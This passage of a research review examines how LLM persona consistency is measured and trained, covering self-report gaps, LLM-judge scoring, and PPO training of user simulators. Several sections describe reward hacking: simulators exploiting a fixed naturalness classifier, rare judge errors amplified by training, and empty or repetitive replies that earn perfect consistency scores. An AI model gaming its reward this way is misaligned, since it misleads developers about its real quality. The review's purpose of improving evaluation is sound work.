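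Much of that link came from having the model's questionnaire answers in the same conversation as the behavioral test. When the two were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, but the one for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive link overall. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link for any of the nine. A consistency test should therefore leave the questionnaire out of the conversation in which it measures behavior. Zhang and colleagues appear to have done this, since they called the model separately for each item, but every call included the persona description, which could shape all the answers.

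Another risk of using a judge to score behaviour is that the judge may agree with a model's self-report when users do not. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared self-reports from models without personas with ratings of their replies by 151 people and three judges. Self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, they had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. This difference was barely statistically significant, so it may not hold up. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same results with two other judges, but all three could share a bias. Their scenarios avoid this problem because they need no judge, and the scenario results matched the self-reports even better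 than the open replies did.

A model can also be consistent but wrong, like a simulated speaker whose first answer to Luo and Laban's questions was already out of character. If a developer wants a blunt persona but the model both describes and plays it as courteous, its consistency score could be close to 1. Maiya and colleagues inferred trait preferences from replies partly to avoid relying on self-description, but those preferences would not reveal this mistake either unless they were compared with an intended character.

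### Consistency as a diagnostic

Zhang and colleagues accept most of this. They call their score an internal-consistency diagnostic, use it to compare ways of building personas, and say that it does not show whether a persona is faithful to a real person. The score is useful within those limits, though a low score is more informative than a high one. If a model calls itself assertive but gives way in every scenario, either the description or the behaviour must be wrong, so the developer has found a fault without needing an outside standard.

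The facet scores can also help a developer find the traits on which a persona's choices and self-report disagree. For the personas with votes, the scenario choices matched the self-report on creative imagination at 0.91 when the prompt listed the traits, but only at 0.48 to 0.59 with the other four descriptions. A developer could then add a sentence or two about the persona's imagination and run the test again.

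Unlike Zhang and colleagues, most chatbot developers wrote the persona they are testing, so they can fill in the 18 statements with the answers they want the character to give and compare both the self-report and the behaviour with those answers. If the self-report matches the intended answers but the behaviour doesn't, the model can describe the persona but isn't acting on it. If the self-report and the behaviour match each other but not the intended answers, the model is playing the wrong character, yet it would still get a high consistency score.

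## Training a chatbot on the consistency score itself

Developers can use a consistency score to find faults in a simulated user, and they can also train the simulator to score higher. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three roles: a chat partner, a student and a mental-health patient. Earlier simulators often fell out of role. Simulated patients with depression became cheerful after a few turns, and simulated students gave up their preferred way of learning to suit the teacher. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) had already combined a reward for consistency with one for sounding natural, but Abdulhai and colleagues took the reward from a language-model judge.

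### One judge, three scores

The judge is a function $J(x, y)$ that returns 1 if an utterance $y$ agrees with a reference $x$, and 0 otherwise. Llama 3.1 70B plays this part. If $P$ is the persona description and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the simulator's replies, prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that agree with the description:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

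Line-to-line consistency compares replies with one another. A reply counts only if it agrees with every earlier one, so the formula takes the minimum:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Suppose the persona is a nurse who lives in Lisbon and dislikes crowds, and the simulator gives these replies over four turns:

| Reply | Agrees with persona | Agrees with all earlier replies |
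|---|---|---|
| "I'm a nurse in Lisbon." | 1 | n/a |
| "I only work nights." | 1 | 1 |
| "I love living in Oslo." | 0 | 0 |
| "My day shifts leave my evenings free." | 1 | 0 |

Prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4, and line-to-line consistency is 1/3. The last reply fits the persona, which doesn't mention shifts, but it contradicts the second.

For the third score, question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes $K$ questions about the persona, each with a correct answer $a_k$. The simulator answers them after every turn, and $\hat a_{t,k}$ is its answer to question $k$ after turn $t$:

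$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

The simulator is asked two questions, one about the nurse's home and one about crowds. If it wrongly answers "Oslo" after the last two turns but gets its other six answers right, it scores 6/8. The simulator can see the persona description when it answers, so this score has the same weakness as the self-reports in the last section.

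Abdulhai and colleagues trained on prompt-to-line consistency. They found line-to-line consistency less reliable because out-of-character replies can agree with each other. In one of their conversations, a character from West Virginia copied her partner's remark about the parks of Duluth, then repeated it twice. All three replies agreed perfectly with one another but contradicted her persona.

### From score to reward

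In training, the simulator (Llama 3.1 8B) talks to a fixed partner, such as a teacher or therapist, and the judge scores each of the simulator's replies. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the simulator in small steps, making replies that scored better than expected more likely.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared PPO with the original model and two other training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate dialogues that three small models produced. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains the model on a fixed set of replies that the judge has already marked as good or bad. Both KTO and PPO started from the SFT model. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

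| Role | Original | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper reports relative increases of 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6% in the score. Its abstract describes the result as a reduction of over 55% in inconsistency, but for the chat partner, inconsistent replies fell from 38.1% to 1.9%, a reduction of 95%.

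Almost none of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, since SFT alone reached 0.980. Mistral 7B, one of the models the chatbot learned to imitate, already scored 0.955 as a chat partner, so imitation may have been enough. The evidence for PPO comes from the student and patient results. The patient's score fell in longer conversations, from 0.95 at 10 lines to 0.88 at 60, but the original model's fell further, from 0.74 to 0.57.

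The judge that supplied the reward also produced every number in the table. This is close to the circularity in Smith and colleagues' work, where chatbots learned from the labels of the classifier that later scored them. The judge also makes mistakes in the paper's examples. It described all five of one student's replies as fitting the persona but marked three of them as contradictions, so the student scored 0.4. Another student was supposed to learn by proposing case studies but mostly paraphrased the teacher's remarks about Napoleon. That student scored 1.0, even though the judge described three of the five replies as contradicting the persona.

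### What people rated

Thirty people rated replies from before and after training. Of the 75 questions, 45 used replies from the three untrained models and 30 used replies from the trained ones, ten for each role. Raters scored consistency from 1 to 6, and Abdulhai and colleagues counted 4 or more as consistent.

In the paper's tables, the judge agrees with people 80% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.55, while people agree with each other 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. The paper's text gives different figures: 77% and 0.40 for the judge with people, and 69% and 0.06 for people with each other. In both sets of figures, the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other, but this can happen even if the judge has a systematic error.

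Neither version gives a separate figure for the trained replies. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the human ratings support the improvement, but ten replies per role are too few to show much. Even if people had rated all ten of the student's replies consistent, the true rate could be as low as 69%, below the untrained student's score of 82%.

### Why validation before training may not last

A judge's accuracy depends on which replies it scores, and training changes those replies. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

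Suppose 99% of a simulator's replies are in character, and the judge approves 90% of those. The other 1% mention the persona's job and then say something the persona never would, and the judge wrongly approves them all. Before training, the judge is right about 89% of replies, and a sample of 200 would contain only about two of these wrongly approved replies.

If each round of training changes the share of each kind of reply in proportion to its approval rate, the ratio of bad replies to good ones grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per round. The two are equally common after about 44 rounds, and after 100 the bad replies make up more than 99% of the total. The judge then approves nearly everything and is right less than 1% of the time. Real training is messier, and a model can't exploit purely random errors, but a rare systematic error can become common this way.

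A judge also has to make finer distinctions to guide training than to compare systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) points out that rough agreement over many outputs may be enough for evaluation, while a training signal has to rank slightly different answers to the same input. In its experiments, judges that looked adequate for evaluation did little to improve the outputs.

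In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded a user simulator for covering its task and for sounding like a real user. In early experiments with a fixed classifier, the simulator exploited the classifier by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns, and reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps. The table shows how often at least one of three detectors not used in training classified the final conversations as human.

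| Naturalness reward | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Fixed classifier | 11.3% |
| Judge rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Judge comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Using the fixed classifier or either judge as a reward made the simulator less natural than using no naturalness reward. Retraining the classifier on the simulator's latest output worked much better, because outputs that the old classifier had wrongly scored as natural became training data for the new one. Even so, two of the three detectors gave the model lower average scores after reinforcement learning than before it, when its pass rate was 68.2%. The strictest detector, which Gul and colleagues trained separately for each simulator, rated the output's average probability of being real at 25.3% before and 9.4% after. These tests measured naturalness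 rather than consistency, and the detectors are also automatic.

### Consistent but empty

A simulator can also get a perfect consistency score without the judge making any mistakes. If the nurse answers "I see" four times, no reply contradicts the persona or an earlier reply, so a judge that looks for contradictions gives 4/4 for consistency with the persona and 3/3 for consistency with earlier replies. Repeating "I'm a nurse in Lisbon" four times earns the same scores. The simulator can still pass the question-and-answer test.

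The reward can discourage the simulator from making new claims. If each new claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the persona, a reply with five independent claims has an expected reward of $0.95^5$, or about 0.77, while an empty reply gets 1.

Abdulhai and colleagues give an example close to this. Anaís, a social-work student who loves cooking, scored 1.0 for five replies that all expressed her enthusiasm for connecting people through food and culture. Two of them also thanked her partner for his interest in her story. These replies were collected before reinforcement learning, so training on this reward would have encouraged more like them.

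Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, warned that a chatbot could maximise their consistency reward by repeating persona facts in this way and ignoring what its partner had said. The reward used a classifier that decides whether a reply follows from a persona fact, contradicts it or does neither. Only replies that followed from a fact earned a positive reward, so "I see" would get about zero. This removes the incentive to give empty replies but strengthens the incentive to repeat the persona.

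It isn't clear whether training made Abdulhai and colleagues' simulators emptier. The trained model had a win rate of 22.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 22.9% for the original, but AlpacaEval tests general instruction following, not playing a persona in a long conversation. They also had GPT-4o mini rate ten conversations per role on several qualities. The patient scored 35% for informativeness and 40% for adapting to the conversation, while the chat partner scored 72% on both. But they published no such ratings for the original model, so the patient's low scores may not be due to training. The scores might also reflect a realistic portrayal of a withdrawn patient.

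### What a second judge can rule out

*From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a more complete set of checks. It presents *DualMem-RL*, a role-playing system for conversations too long for a model to use effectively. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues in the last section.) A small model reads the conversation in pieces and stores facts, along with the character's interpretation of them. A separate model uses these notes to write the reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply for format and in-character quality, and this score is used to train the small model. The model that writes the replies stays fixed, which probably leaves less room for exploiting the judge than training that model directly would.

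GPT-5.1 also scored the finished system from 1 to 5 on information richness, logical quality, character consistency and conversational attractiveness. DualMem-RL averaged 4.16, compared with 3.94 to 4.01 for eight other memory systems.

To check for bias towards the training judge, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro score replies to 200 queries from three of the systems. DualMem-RL led O-Mem, one of the other memory systems, by about 0.19 points with either judge, so the lead is unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-5.1. Both judges could still be biased in the same way, for example towards confident psychological explanations.

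The reported agreement of over 99% between the judges is less informative because it compares their average scores for each system, not their scores for individual replies. The same formula gives about 95% agreement between GPT-5.1's scores for O-Mem and DualMem-RL, even though the study treats the difference between those systems as important.

A second judge that answers the same question as the first won't prevent empty consistency, because two perfect judges would both label "I see" as not contradicting the nurse's persona.

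### What fresh human ratings can rule out

Two people also rated replies to the 200 queries. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with each other, and 0.82 and 0.84 with GPT-5.1's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1's scores track human judgement and don't just reflect the training reward.

The correlations support the first conclusion but not the second. The paper doesn't identify which systems wrote the replies, so they may not have come from the trained one. Even if they did, GPT-5.1 could overrate every DualMem-RL reply by 0.15 points without changing the correlation, and that would account for DualMem-RL's whole lead over the best other system. Comparing the systems' average human scores would test this directly.

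The study has somewhat better evidence against exploitation. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions separately from the same base model, which averaged 4.02 without training. The version trained only by imitation, without reward from GPT-5.1, averaged 4.15, almost the same as DualMem-RL's 4.16. This shows that a model can gain a lead of this size without exploiting the judge, but it doesn't rule out that DualMem-RL did exploit it. The advantage of reinforcement learning was clearer in conversations of 256,000 tokens, where DualMem-RL still scored 4.12 while the imitation version's score fell. However, the checks with people and Gemini appear to cover only the shorter conversations.

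Mesgar and colleagues tested this more directly, with a simpler design. Seven people rated 100 pairs of replies, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The share of replies they judged consistent with the persona rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, and the share that contradicted it fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. Their average rating for fluency and relevance rose from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5. This rating matters because people who only look for contradictions would also give an empty reply full marks.

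Another option is to ask people which reply came from a real user. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) recruited 360 participants to choose between a real reply and a generated one, testing one model trained by imitation and two trained by reinforcement learning. This test could expose a simulator that keeps reciting its persona, but a reply can seem human without fitting the intended character.

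### What separate quality scores can rule out

Scoring quality is the most direct way to discourage empty replies. DualMem-RL's score for information richness would fall if the character said little, and its score for logical quality penalises vague advice that avoids taking a position. However, GPT-5.1 gives all four scores, so a bias in its judgements could raise them together.

Developers can also add quality measures to the reward. Mesgar and colleagues added rewards for relevance and fluency and a penalty for repeated words. Gul and colleagues gave no reward to conversations that copied the task description or an earlier message word for word. They also hid the detailed list of goals from the simulator, so that it couldn't earn full marks for covering the task by paraphrasing its instructions. These measures block known shortcuts, but the model can also learn to exploit a quality score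 that is part of the reward, so developers should keep at least one quality score out of training.

Reading the trained system's replies can reveal faults that nobody thought to score, though individual examples don't show how common those faults are. Zhang and colleagues found a character that gave noncommittal advice about whether to refuse a team-building task, although its stored notes contained a firm view on the subject.

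To check the judge after training, a developer needs a random sample of the trained chatbot's replies. The judge may approve nearly all of them, which makes kappa almost useless, so the main concern is how many approvals are wrong. If people check 100 approved replies and find no errors, the true share of wrong approvals is probably below about 3%. The same people should also rate whether each reply adds anything to the conversation. The result applies only to that version of the chatbot, because further training on the same judge can produce new errors that the judge misses.
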